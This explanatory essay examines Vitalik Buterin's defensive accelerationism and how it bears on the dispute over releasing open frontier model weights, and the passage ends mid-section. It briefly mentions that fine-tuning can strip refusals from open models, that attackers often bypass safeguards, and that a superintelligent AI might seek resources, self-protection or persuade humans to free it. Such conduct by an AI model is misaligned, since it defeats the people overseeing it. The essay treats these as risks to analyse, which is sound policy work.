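# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) as a proposed synthesis of AI openness and AI safety

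## The dispute over open model weights and the origins of d/acc

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a proposal about which technologies people should hurry to build. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced it in a November 2023 essay. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, later summarized it as building technologies that make defense easier, without giving more power to central authorities. The idea covers many areas besides AI, including pandemics and computer security. Its supporters also offer it as a way to resolve the dispute over whether AI companies should let anyone download their most capable models or keep them on their own servers.

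### Open weights

A language model is, physically, a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, the model's parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most people who use a leading commercial model never touch its weights: they send text to the company's servers and get text back. A developer who releases open weights puts the file itself on the internet. (The training data and code often stay private, which is why many programmers object to calling such models "open source".)

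A researcher who has the file can examine the model's internal workings as it runs instead of inferring them from its answers. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. A firm that works in a minor language can train the model further on its own texts, which is called fine-tuning. These users no longer depend on the developer, who cannot raise the price, suddenly change the model's behavior or close their accounts.

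When a developer releases a model's weights, it gives up control over how others use the model. A company that hosts its own model can log and filter requests, ban accounts, and patch weaknesses, but it can do none of this to a copy that someone else runs. The copy is still trained to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds it can undo this with further training. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, concludes that nobody can contain such a model after its release, and that existing rules and safeguards are not equal to the risk. Researchers have also tried removing dangerous knowledge from the weights, but so far a limited amount of extra training can often undo the removal, according to *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article in the security trade publication Help Net Security.

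Closed models are also vulnerable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. The main difference is that a company hosting a closed model may notice the attack, fix the vulnerability and cut the attacker off. The 2026 edition found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open weights, according to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

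Developers also cannot take back weights once they publish them, but they can publish withheld weights later, so anyone who is unsure about the danger has a reason to wait. It is less clear how much waiting helps. As of November 2025, Bengio's panel put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that lag holds, a single company that withholds its weights only delays public access to an equally capable model, unless every other developer at that level withholds theirs too.

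### What each side fears

People who favor releasing model weights worry most about concentrated power. If a few companies hold the only copies of the best systems, those companies, or a government that can pressure them, decide who may use those systems and for what, and outsiders cannot properly check how the systems behave. This was the main argument of a letter that 235 companies signed in July 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

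The AI safety camp worries about misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when someone removes a model's refusals and uses it to do harm, for instance in the cyberattacks and biological attacks that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, named in his answer to that letter. Loss of control is when the AI system itself acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop it. Open weights make loss of control worse because there is no way to turn off every copy.

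The danger could come from the company that owns the model, the person who uses it, or the model itself. A measure against one of these dangers can do nothing about another, or make it worse. Keeping the weights private hinders a bioterrorist but gives the company more power, and it does little about a model that goes wrong inside the company.

The camps also overlap. Many people hold all of these fears but disagree about which is most urgent, and Amodei said in the same answer that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

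### Offense and defense

Much of the disagreement is over a factual question, whether attackers or defenders gain more when everybody has a capable model. Scholars of war call this the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect, in a given domain and with given technology. *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), used the idea to explain why states that would prefer peace still threaten each other. What one state does for its own safety tends to make its neighbors less safe, so they arm in turn. The pressure eases when defense has the advantage. Stephen Van Evera (1998) stated the related hypothesis that war is more likely when conquest is easy. He also warned of "illusions of offense dominance", in which people wrongly believe that attack has the advantage, and admitted that he had no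 ready cure for them. Confident claims about the balance for AI may be mistaken in the same way.

Buterin (2023) uses Switzerland as an example in *My techno-optimism*. The country leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he asks how such a loosely governed place survived among stronger neighbors. He credits good political strategy and the mountains, which make the country hard to invade. On the open Eurasian steppe, which has few natural barriers to an army, he finds the opposite of good government. He concludes that people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a strong ruler to protect them. Two or three historical cases do not prove this, and Buterin offers them as illustrations. But the claim explains why he thinks safety and the spreading of power go together, although people in the dispute over open weights usually treat them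 as competing goals.

### The order in which technologies arrive

Unlike terrain, technology keeps shifting the balance between offense and defense, so people can try to shift it on purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy differential technological development in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argues that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, and no ban will be completely effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but if a self-replicating machine could destroy the biosphere, a single violation might be enough to do so. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom therefore advises slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of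 the others.

In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom's main concern at the time was nanotechnology, and he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers had the means of attack. He reasoned that once many people share a technology, it is extremely hard to stop it from spreading further. Critics of open weights now make much the same argument about model files on the internet.

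The principle doesn't specify who should slow some technologies and speed up others, and Bostrom's own answers would alarm most defenders of openness. He counted surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously. In an extreme case, he was willing to have a powerful state strike first at a country that refused to regulate a dangerous technology. He also wanted superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly all fields, to come early because he thought it could help with the other risks, though few people in the safety camp would now make the case in those terms.

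Buterin adopted the principle but changed its politics. He traces d/acc to the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that overlaps heavily with AI safety, and he points readers to a fuller exposition by Oxford researchers from 2022. For an effective altruist, he writes, d/acc is a "re-branding" of the idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He concedes that technologies cannot always be sorted neatly into offensive and defensive. Nuclear weapons favor offense, for instance, but nuclear power favors neither side. He thinks borderline cases do not invalidate the principle, any more than they invalidate the idea of freedom. That seems fair for vaccines and air filters, but the principle is much harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because the same file can serve both attackers and defenders.

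### From e/acc to d/acc

The name d/acc is a play on e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, a movement that favors faster technological progress in general and opposes restraints on it. According to Know Your Meme, a website that records internet culture, the term e/acc appeared on Twitter at the end of May 2022. Within a day or so, an account called Beff Jezos was describing the movement as a revolt of machine-learning engineers against "gatekeepers" who wanted to control the power of AI. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the movement a theory drawn from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes later revealed that Guillaume Verdon ran the Jezos account. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, among the movement's prominent sympathizers, and presents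 AI safety and effective altruism as its chief adversaries.

The best-known expression of this mood is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He reasons that growth depends on technology because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He considers AI the most general technology, a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and many other causes. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls deaths that an AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder".

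Andreessen counts the harm that delaying AI would cause but not the harm that AI itself might cause, and he does not try to show that the latter is small. He mentions "existential risk" in the manifesto only as one of several names, including "sustainability" and "tech ethics", for what he considers a sixty-year campaign of demoralization. He also does not discuss open weights. Accelerationism and the defense of open models are separate positions, but many people hold both because both set them against gatekeepers.

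Buterin replied on 27 November, six weeks later, with an essay of some 10,000 words. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, accurately reported in Fortune that the essay endorsed many elements of the manifesto and asked for more caution on AI. Buterin thinks that delaying technology in general by even a decade does enormous harm, and that the American drug regulator is far too slow. He disagrees with Andreessen about the direction technology should take. He thinks some kinds of technology improve the world much more reliably than others, and he does not believe that the pursuit of profit will lead people to develop those kinds. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to restore it.

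Buterin shares the worst fears of both camps. He takes seriously the risk that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, and he cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance at 5 to 10 percent on average. He is just as worried that AI will let a tiny elite, "or even a 5-person board", permanently oppress a country, since machines can be used to monitor everyone and robot soldiers do not refuse orders.

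That same month, the board of OpenAI had tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, refused to explain why, and faced a staff revolt. Buterin saw this as the failure of a class of plans in which a few people get great and opaque power and everyone else hopes they will use it well. He had also been running social media polls that asked whether people would rather see one body monopolize highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. Across nine polls, he varied the platform and the would-be monopolist. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small, as he grants, and the followers of a cryptocurrency founder are presumably warier of monopolies than most people. Still, the result suggests public support for a position that is neither "build it as fast as possible" nor "let the responsible people build it".

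In his acknowledgments, Buterin thanks people on both sides of the dispute for feedback and review. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds a good deal of AI safety research, are among those who fear a catastrophe. Sriram Krishnan was then a partner at Andreessen's firm. Buterin therefore had the draft reviewed by people who disagree with each other, though the acknowledgments are not evidence that any of them agreed with him.

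### What would count as reconciling the camps

Buterin told effective altruists that d/acc was their own principle under a new name, and he told followers of e/acc that it was a more selective subspecies of theirs. But a formula can please two groups because each interprets it differently, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as success. Three tests seem reasonable.

1. **Both camps accept the program.** This has to mean more than applause for the parts that each side wanted anyway. Better vaccines and safer software have few enemies. An accelerationist who agrees that some kinds of AI should wait would be much stronger evidence, and so would a safety advocate who gives up a central control that he had thought necessary.
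2. **It settles what to do about open frontier weights.** Suppose that a developer has just trained one of the most capable models in existence and could publish the file tomorrow. Someone who accepts d/acc should be able to say whether to publish, or at least what it depends on. If one follower says yes because release spreads power, and another says no because this model would help attackers most, they have a common vocabulary and the same dispute as before.
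3. **It answers the risks that each camp fears most.** These are concentrated power on one side, and misuse and loss of control on the other. Agreement is no help here, because everyone could sign up to a program that leaves them all exposed. The reverse is possible too: d/acc might be the best policy available and still fail to win over either camp.

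## What d/acc proposes and what it says about open models

Buterin's case for d/acc starts from the view, shared with accelerationists, that technology has done enormous good. In his 2023 essay, he points to a chart of life expectancy over the last century, where the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger than the dips from the world wars and China's Great Leap Forward. He expects more gains on this scale, possibly including an end to aging. He worries about slowing even one sector because so many others are connected to it.

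He argues that some of this progress, as with the ozone layer, came only because people aimed for it. Decades of concern about the climate pushed engineers, companies and governments to improve solar panels. Public concern could do the same for technologies that make people safer.

Buterin is generally optimistic about technology, but he makes an exception for AI because he thinks it is a new kind of mind that may overtake the human one. He compares its arrival to humans surpassing monkeys, or to the origin of life. People who dismiss worries about AI tend to class it with the printing press, the airplane and contraception. He agrees that opponents of those technologies were wrong, but thinks AI belongs in a much smaller class. His main reason for fearing extinction is instrumental convergence, AI safety researchers' term for the idea that an AI with almost any goal can pursue it better if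 it has more resources and is itself safe. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are an obvious threat to the AI's safety. He calls this a speculative hypothesis and tells readers to be wary of it, but he gives it some weight because it has survived more than a decade of criticism.

A benevolent superintelligence would not satisfy Buterin either. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligent AI they would like to live in, the most common answer by far was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where machines called Minds look after everybody. Buterin objects that the Minds run everything and the humans are in effect their pets. He also doesn't think humans could stay in command, as they do in *Star Trek*. He compares the machine's position to that of an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. He thinks the adult, given enough time to talk, could persuade the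 child to sign a paper setting the adult free, and he expects a superintelligent machine to do the same with us.

Buterin also fears what people will do with AI. The Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" means that even a despot has limited reach. Modern transport has already made distance less of an obstacle for despots, and Buterin thinks AI could remove the limit on how many people they can watch, since software can watch everyone at once.

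Giving some authority the power to control AI might stop a rogue AI from killing everyone, but the same power could make a tyranny permanent. Buterin therefore looks for protections that don't depend on such an authority.

### Why he ties defense to decentralization

Buterin argues partly from geography, extending his Swiss example to island states and to Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where communities long lived outside any state. Where defense is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

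Another of Buterin's reasons comes from a crowdfunding experiment. Gitcoin Grants funds projects around Ethereum and lets small donors steer a pool of matching money. After some Twitter influencers did very well in one round, Buterin proposed letting people also pay to take money away from a project. Gitcoin tried it, and many people hated it. He concluded that groups without a central authority are reasonably good at rewarding but very bad at punishing, which is why even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a board.

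So a society that wants to manage without a strong central authority needs to have less to punish. Secure software gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and fast vaccines remove the need to go after people for spreading a disease. In *My response to AI 2027*, an essay on a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027, Buterin (2025) calls this approach "armor the sheep", in contrast to hunting down all the wolves.

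One crowdfunding round is weak evidence about human nature, but the reasoning is sound. It shows only that good defenses make decentralization easier, not that the defenses themselves are decentralized. A national missile shield, for example, is defensive but has one owner. Buterin therefore makes decentralization a separate requirement. In the 2025 essay on d/acc, he considers, for each part of the formula, what happens to people who give it up.

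Some people want decentralized acceleration and don't care whether it favors defense. A few of them call themselves d/acc while describing their focus as offense. Buterin grants that they may avoid a dictatorship by the particular group they fear. But he argues that where attacking is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as the protector and keeping power permanently. He adds that they have no good answer to the risk that humans as a whole lose power to AIs.

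Others would accept central control for the sake of safety. Buterin objects that the danger often comes from the center. His example is Covid. He says that research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne, and that coercive measures led to a backlash that could last for decades.

Finally, people can favor decentralized defense and try to hold technology back. They give up the benefits of growth and have to worry about cheating, because whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead. Buterin admits restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but he doesn't believe it can work forever. Still, he wrote in July 2025 that superintelligent AI would be less risky in ten years than in three, and he has suggested legal liability and an emergency cut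 in computing power as ways to gain time.

### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defensive technology by whether it protects the physical world or the world of information. He divides physical defense by scale, separating large things, such as buildings and power grids, from microscopic ones, such as viruses. He divides the defense of information by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls it cyber defense when they agree easily, as they do about a thief who empties a digital wallet, and info defense when they don't, as with who is spreading misinformation.

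For large-scale physical defense, he is more interested in infrastructure that keeps working during a disaster than in weapons. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blasts and radiation. One of his examples is Starlink, a satellite internet service. A user's dish connects directly to satellites, so it still works when an army destroys the local cables and phone masts, as Ukrainians have found. But a single company owns the network and can switch it off, which is why defense and decentralization need separate checks. Solar panels with batteries, which he also recommends, meet both requirements better.

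In biology, the technologies he has helped to fund include far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria but also harms skin and eyes. Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, and the outermost layer of skin absorbs most of it before it reaches living cells. A ceiling lamp could therefore clean the air in an occupied room, and it doesn't have to be tailored to a particular virus.

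His favorite tools for cyber defense come from cryptography. One is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a person prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a website wants to give each citizen of a country one vote. Modern passports contain data digitally signed by the government. A voter's phone can check that signature privately and send the website only a short proof that the check succeeded, along with a code that would repeat if the same passport voted twice. The website can then keep out bots and double voters without learning anyone's name.

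Buterin's main example of info defense is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter. Users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The system shows a note when people who usually disagree both find it helpful, so no editor has to rule on what is true. If it only counted approvals, the larger political faction would always win. Buterin admits that one could accuse him of "shoehorning" when he calls some of these social tools defensive, since they mostly help well-meaning people agree.

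### A pandemic in 2042

Buterin's 2025 essay on d/acc gives his most detailed picture of success in a short story set in 2042. A dangerous new virus has reached the reader's city. Scientists published its genetic sequence yesterday, and people can already download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it from a single breath or fifteen minutes in a room. Open instructions for a vaccine should follow within weeks, and any modern medical facility will have the equipment to make it. Most people do nothing and rely on the filters and ventilation that nearly every building now has. The reader has an immune condition, so an AI assistant on the reader's own device picks out restaurants with safe air. It uses measurements from many thousands of other people's devices, which cryptography keeps anonymous.

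About 60 percent of people follow a simple protocol of putting on a mask if the tester beeps and staying home if they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over. Simulations suggest that twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

Could 60 percent be enough? Buterin doesn't say how contagious the virus is, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Epidemiologists use the basic reproduction number, R₀, for the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. With precautions the number falls to some lower value R, and the outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose that clean air divides transmission by F, that a share c of people follow the protocol, and that doing so prevents a share e of the infections they would otherwise pass on. Then:

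$$R = \frac{R_0}{F}\,(1 - c\,e)$$

Let R₀ be 6 and e be 0.8. In the story, c is 0.6. For F, we can use 4, the figure Buterin suggests for better air in his response to *AI 2027*. Then R = 1.5 × 0.52 = 0.78. If 1,000 people have the virus at the start and each round of infection takes six days, about 80 people catch it in the tenth round, two months later. R would be 1.5 with clean air alone, which would mean almost 58,000 infections in the tenth round, and about 3.1 with the protocol alone.

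The filters matter so much because 40 percent of people ignore the protocol. Even if everyone else followed it perfectly, it could reduce transmission by a factor of 2.5 at most. The story therefore depends on society having paid for the filters long before anyone needed them.

In the same response, Buterin combines three measures. He supposes that better air cuts transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. The product is 18, and he claims a reduction of "perhaps 10-20x", enough to stop even measles. The usual estimate of measles' R₀ is 12 to 18, so an 18-fold reduction would just about stop it, but a 10-fold reduction would not. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each measure works equally well on the transmission the others miss. An office filter does nothing for somebody who catches the virus from a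 sick relative at home, which is where the protocol sends people who test positive. His factors are round guesses, and the real product could be much smaller. But he is right that several partial measures can stop an epidemic that none of them could stop alone, without anybody forcing the reluctant 40 percent.

### "Survive and thrive", and who pays

The first version of d/acc was mostly a list of protections. By 2025 Buterin thought this was too little, because people also need some idea of what they want to do once they are safe. He added an axis to his chart that runs from "survive" to "thrive", and argued that the same research often helps with both. Solar panels and batteries help an economy grow and also keep a town running when the grid fails. Much recent Covid research looks at how the virus persists in the body, as a possible cause of long Covid, and he thinks persistent viruses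 may also matter for Alzheimer's disease and aging. If he is right about this overlap, defense takes less extra work than it seems to, since some of it comes as a by-product of things people want anyway.

The money is still a problem. A company that sells a vaccine can charge for it because competitors may not copy it. A group that publishes the recipe for free gives up that income, and d/acc asks inventors to do this kind of thing routinely, because it aims to minimize central points of control. Buterin acknowledges that this frustrates many ordinary business models, and that the leading projects in most d/acc fields are still proprietary. He therefore considers better funding for public goods essential. (A public good, in his sense, is a project that benefits very large groups of people but has no obvious way to charge them.)

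He knows that people distrust such funding because governments have used it to justify central planning, or because it rewards whatever sounds good. He answers the first worry with quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants, which gives broad support more weight than wealth and has no committee picking the winners. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If a hundred people give one dollar each, the project gets 10,000 dollars, most of it from a matching pool. If one person gives a hundred dollars, the project gets only that hundred. Organizers scale the totals down when the pool is too small.

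In practice, projects campaigned for votes, and useful software that nobody sees got no funding. In deep funding, Buterin's next attempt, people answer easier questions. He cites a study in which people offered about 80 dollars to save birds whether the number of birds was 2,000 or 200,000, which suggests that people are bad at judging large values directly. A juror in deep funding says only which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models then fill in the comparisons that no juror made, and the mechanism gives the most weight to the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

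These designs are clever, but they have mostly helped a cryptocurrency community that already had money to give away. Balvi, Buterin's fund for pandemic defenses, exists because of what he calls a "large accidental windfall" of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. Providing clean air in every building would require much steadier funding.

### AI tools, and a merger with them

Buterin acknowledges that none of these technologies deals directly with superintelligence. He proposes building AI as a tool that extends what a person can do, and avoiding highly autonomous agents. For example, an image generator that takes one instruction and returns a finished picture leaves the human little to do. He would prefer something more like Photoshop, where the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft.

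He doesn't expect tools to be enough for long. He reasons that unless a world government can find every small group experimenting with computer chips, somebody will eventually build a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than ours, and people who operate tools by hand will not keep up. So he wants people and machines to be more closely connected. Brain-computer interfaces could shorten the exchange between them from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps might include biological improvements to the brain and finally uploading minds to computers, so that the superintelligence is partly us. Because these interfaces can read from and write to people's minds, he wants an open-source movement focused on security to lead the work.

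He also sees a political advantage in d/acc. In 2023, it seemed to him that AI safety advocates were mainly telling developers to just stop, while e/acc supporters were telling them they were already heroes. With d/acc, developers can keep building and making money if they choose their projects more carefully.

The plan has a weakness that follows from Buterin's own argument. He believes that in any competition, civilizations that let machines decide will outperform those where humans insist on control. Companies face the same pressure, because an agent that doesn't wait for its user will often be faster and cheaper than a tool that does. Merging humans with machines might one day remove this disadvantage, but Buterin doesn't explain what would keep companies from adopting such agents before the interfaces are ready.

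### Open defenses and open weights

When Buterin calls for openness, he usually means openness of the defenses themselves. Balvi insists that the projects it funds be open source, for practical reasons. People are more likely to trust a vaccine if outsiders can inspect it, and a published recipe lets any country make its own supply. Publishing the designs for an air filter also gives attackers very little help.

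Buterin also wants people to be able to verify the devices they depend on. Published code is of limited use if the phone secretly runs something else. For software, one remedy is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Hardware is harder to verify because nobody can tell what a finished chip does by looking at its case. In his response to *AI 2027*, Buterin mentions IRIS, an effort to make chips easier to inspect, as a starting point. He expects critical components will eventually need factories designed around verification from the beginning.

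In July 2025 Buterin also moved from preferring permissive licenses to leaning toward copyleft, as he explains in *When open source becomes mainstream, why do I abandon permissive licensing*. A permissive license lets anyone use published code for any purpose, including in products whose own code is secret. A copyleft license requires people to share what they build from the code on the same terms, though most such licenses require this only of those who distribute the result. He changed his mind partly because of an argument about economies of scale. If one party has twice another's resources, and doubling resources more than doubles progress, it might have 2.02 times as much next year, and the gap keeps growing until one party controls everything. In the past, knowledge leaked out as workers changed jobs and rivals took products apart, which slowed this down. Companies can now let customers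 use a product without letting them examine or change it, so he thinks society should actively push technology to spread. He likes copyleft because it does this without a central planner.

That description of a closed product fits a commercial AI model very well, but this doesn't make the essay a case for open weights, because a license governs only what somebody has already chosen to share. Copyleft might oblige a company that builds on an open model to publish its improvements, but it cannot make a company publish a model it trained from scratch. It also has no bearing on whether publishing would be safe.

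Buterin has written less about open weights for frontier models, and more cautiously. In 2023 he doubted that a balance of power among many AIs would last, although people who want everyone to have powerful models often argue that the AIs would keep each other in check. The Ethereum community had reduced the largest program's share of its network from above 70 percent to under 45, but only through years of deliberate effort to stop any one program from dominating. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, Buterin explained that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and one sudden breakthrough could decide which AI dominates.

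He made only one suggestion about open models in that essay, and he posed it as a question. He asked whether his poll respondents, who had preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, would support a ban on extremely advanced AI research combined with compulsory open source for every model that remained legal. Openness would reduce the profit motive and give people more equal access. The ban would prevent the most dangerous models from being built, so nobody would have to decide whether to release them openly.

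In 2024 Buterin wanted strict rules for large AI models, while small ones, CoinGape reported, would be exempt. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as saying that "superintelligent AI is very risky and we should not rush into it". In the same posts he described open models that run on consumer hardware as a hedge against a future in which a few central servers mediate most human thought, and judged them less likely to cause a catastrophe than corporate or military AI. He was not persuaded that SB-1047, a California safety bill that failed in 2024, threatened open source, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 he wrote that the most powerful models would probably be closed anyway.

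A threshold based on size becomes less protective as small models improve. Buterin himself estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If a large model is too dangerous to go unregulated now, a small one may be just as dangerous by 2031, and the exemption would let anyone download it. The threshold gives people time to build defenses, so its value depends on how well they use that time.

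Buterin came closest to a position on the frontier in July 2025, in his response to *AI 2027*. Many people oppose open weights because they think defense is hopeless and want a well-meaning developer to reach superintelligence first. He replies that defense is hopeless precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so an "open source bad" attitude can add to the danger. But he says he would "definitely not go so far" as to call faster progress at the frontier good just because somebody does it in the open. He wants others to stay near the leader without the leader speeding up.

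This still doesn't settle whether a developer should publish a new frontier model. Releasing the weights would help rivals keep up, as he wants, but it would probably also help them push the frontier forward, which he opposes. The choice is harder because he thinks people will need an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can warn them when a more powerful system tries to manipulate them. He imagines this defender as only "slightly less" superintelligent than the attacker. A company could offer such a defender from its servers, but users would then have to trust the company. For users to run it themselves, somebody has to release the weights of a model nearly as capable as the best in existence, and he wants to regulate those models most strictly.

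## Other programs for building defenses, and how open each is

Buterin is one of several people who want protective technology to arrive sooner. Some took the idea from him, while others came to it through public policy or the business of selling AI models. They differ a good deal over who should control the defenses, and several don't address open weights.

### Startups at Entrepreneurs First

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneurs First (EF), a London investor that backs people before they have a company. In 2023 he advised the British government on its AI Safety Institute and helped lead the negotiations for the AI summit at Bletchley Park. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) writes that he can then address AI risk in the private sector by helping people start defensive companies. He thinks society can either "blunt the spear", by banning or regulating a dangerous technology,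 or "strengthen the shield".

Under its usual terms, EF pays participants' living costs for twelve weeks while they look for a co-founder and try out ideas. If it likes the result, it invests $125,000 for 8 percent of the company, valuing it at about $1.56 million. It adds $125,000 through a SAFE, a contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. The def/acc group was due to start in London in September 2024, and Clifford planned to run the program himself and advise every team.

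Clifford recommends Buterin's essay, but his version of def/acc leaves out decentralization. He writes that a recent book about nuclear war would have ended happily after a few pages if missile defenses were better. He counts such defenses as def/acc, though they would fail Buterin's requirement of decentralization. He also wants to give governments better tools against terrorists who use AI. Some of his other interests, such as "Community notes for everything", are closer to Buterin's.

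Clifford takes no position on open weights in the announcement, and the startups could build on open or closed models. Microsoft offered them up to $350,000 in credits for its cloud service, which hosts both OpenAI's closed models and Meta's open Llama 3.

There is little public evidence of results. *Hacking away at p doom*, an account by EF interns Prince and Josh, says the cohort "created companies building defensive technologies" but doesn't name any. The interns later ran a hackathon where a dozen teams had twelve hours to build something that would improve AI safety and could become a large business. The business requirement matters for the whole approach because a firm can charge a bank for software that keeps hackers out, but venture capital will probably leave public goods such as clean air to donors and governments.

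### Plurality

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, work mainly on how large groups can cooperate despite their differences. They call this program Plurality and published a book of that name in 2024. They wrote it in public with many volunteers and gave up the copyright. Weyl had earlier helped Buterin devise quadratic funding, so the two programs share some mechanisms.

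One of the tools they promote is Polis, which is open-source software for large discussions. Participants submit short statements, and others can agree, disagree or pass, but not reply. The software groups people who vote alike, then picks out the statements that get support in every group. In Taiwan, organizers used it in 2015 to find common ground on how to regulate Uber. Buterin writes that very similar ideas lie behind Polis and Community Notes, but that Polis suits people who are reasonably cooperative, while Community Notes has to work among people who are trying to cheat it.

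Plurality is open in the sense that anyone can take part and inspect the tools. A government can use Polis whether or not any company publishes its model weights. The method might help a country decide its rules on open weights, but it doesn't determine what those rules should be.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Most plans for managing AI risk try to control which systems people build and who can get them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that this becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They want society to put more effort into adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. For example, even if everybody has a model that can imitate a customer's voice, a bank can call the customer back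 before it moves any money. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, not a replacement for them.

In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a related argument about timing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They propose keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and adding technical safeguards. (Schmidt, a former head of Google, had also agreed to help with Clifford's program, so people can evidently support building defenses without supporting openness.) Toner agrees that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks easier and that society isn't ready, but disagrees that the solution is to restrict access indefinitely.

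Her reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. She says something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can therefore watch the frontier by concentrating on a few huge clusters, but to stop novices from ever getting help with smallpox, it would have to control smaller and smaller computers.

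She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that real nonproliferation was enormously costly and was somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

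Toner would rather make the most of the adaptation window, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Once a frontier model can do something dangerous, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can use the time before then to train power grid operators, build the new model's capabilities into security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Many of these measures don't involve AI. Toner says she is no expert in computer security or biosecurity and offers them only as a sketch.

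Toner therefore wants developers of new frontier models to wait before publishing the weights. She supports the current pattern, in which the most advanced models stay private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities so that preparation can start sooner. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, she often finds that they too want only a delay of a year or two.

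Toner limits her claim to misuse, and she is much less confident that adaptation would help against loss of control. She is also pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years.

So far, governments and companies have done little of this work in a way that anyone can evaluate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested". Researchers are still working out how to measure a society's readiness. One attempt, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), first defines the outcome of interest, such as resilience to a forecast shock, then chooses what to measure based on hypotheses about how that shock would happen. Even the goal is disputed, because coping with a shock usually means preserving the existing system, while adapting may mean replacing it.

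### A share of the models' labor

Completing Toner's list would take an enormous amount of work. One proposal from the effective altruism movement is that AI developers should use their own models to do some of it.

The proposal uses the term "cognitive assets" for all the artificial thinking that a developer can produce in a given period. The quantity depends mostly on computing power, and the quality depends on the models' abilities. A developer can sell these assets to customers, as it does now, or use them for AI research, which leads to better models and so to more assets. Supporters fear that this loop could produce systems far beyond human ability within months or years. They want developers to commit a substantial fraction of the assets to defense instead, including security software, protection against pandemics, and research on keeping AI under control.

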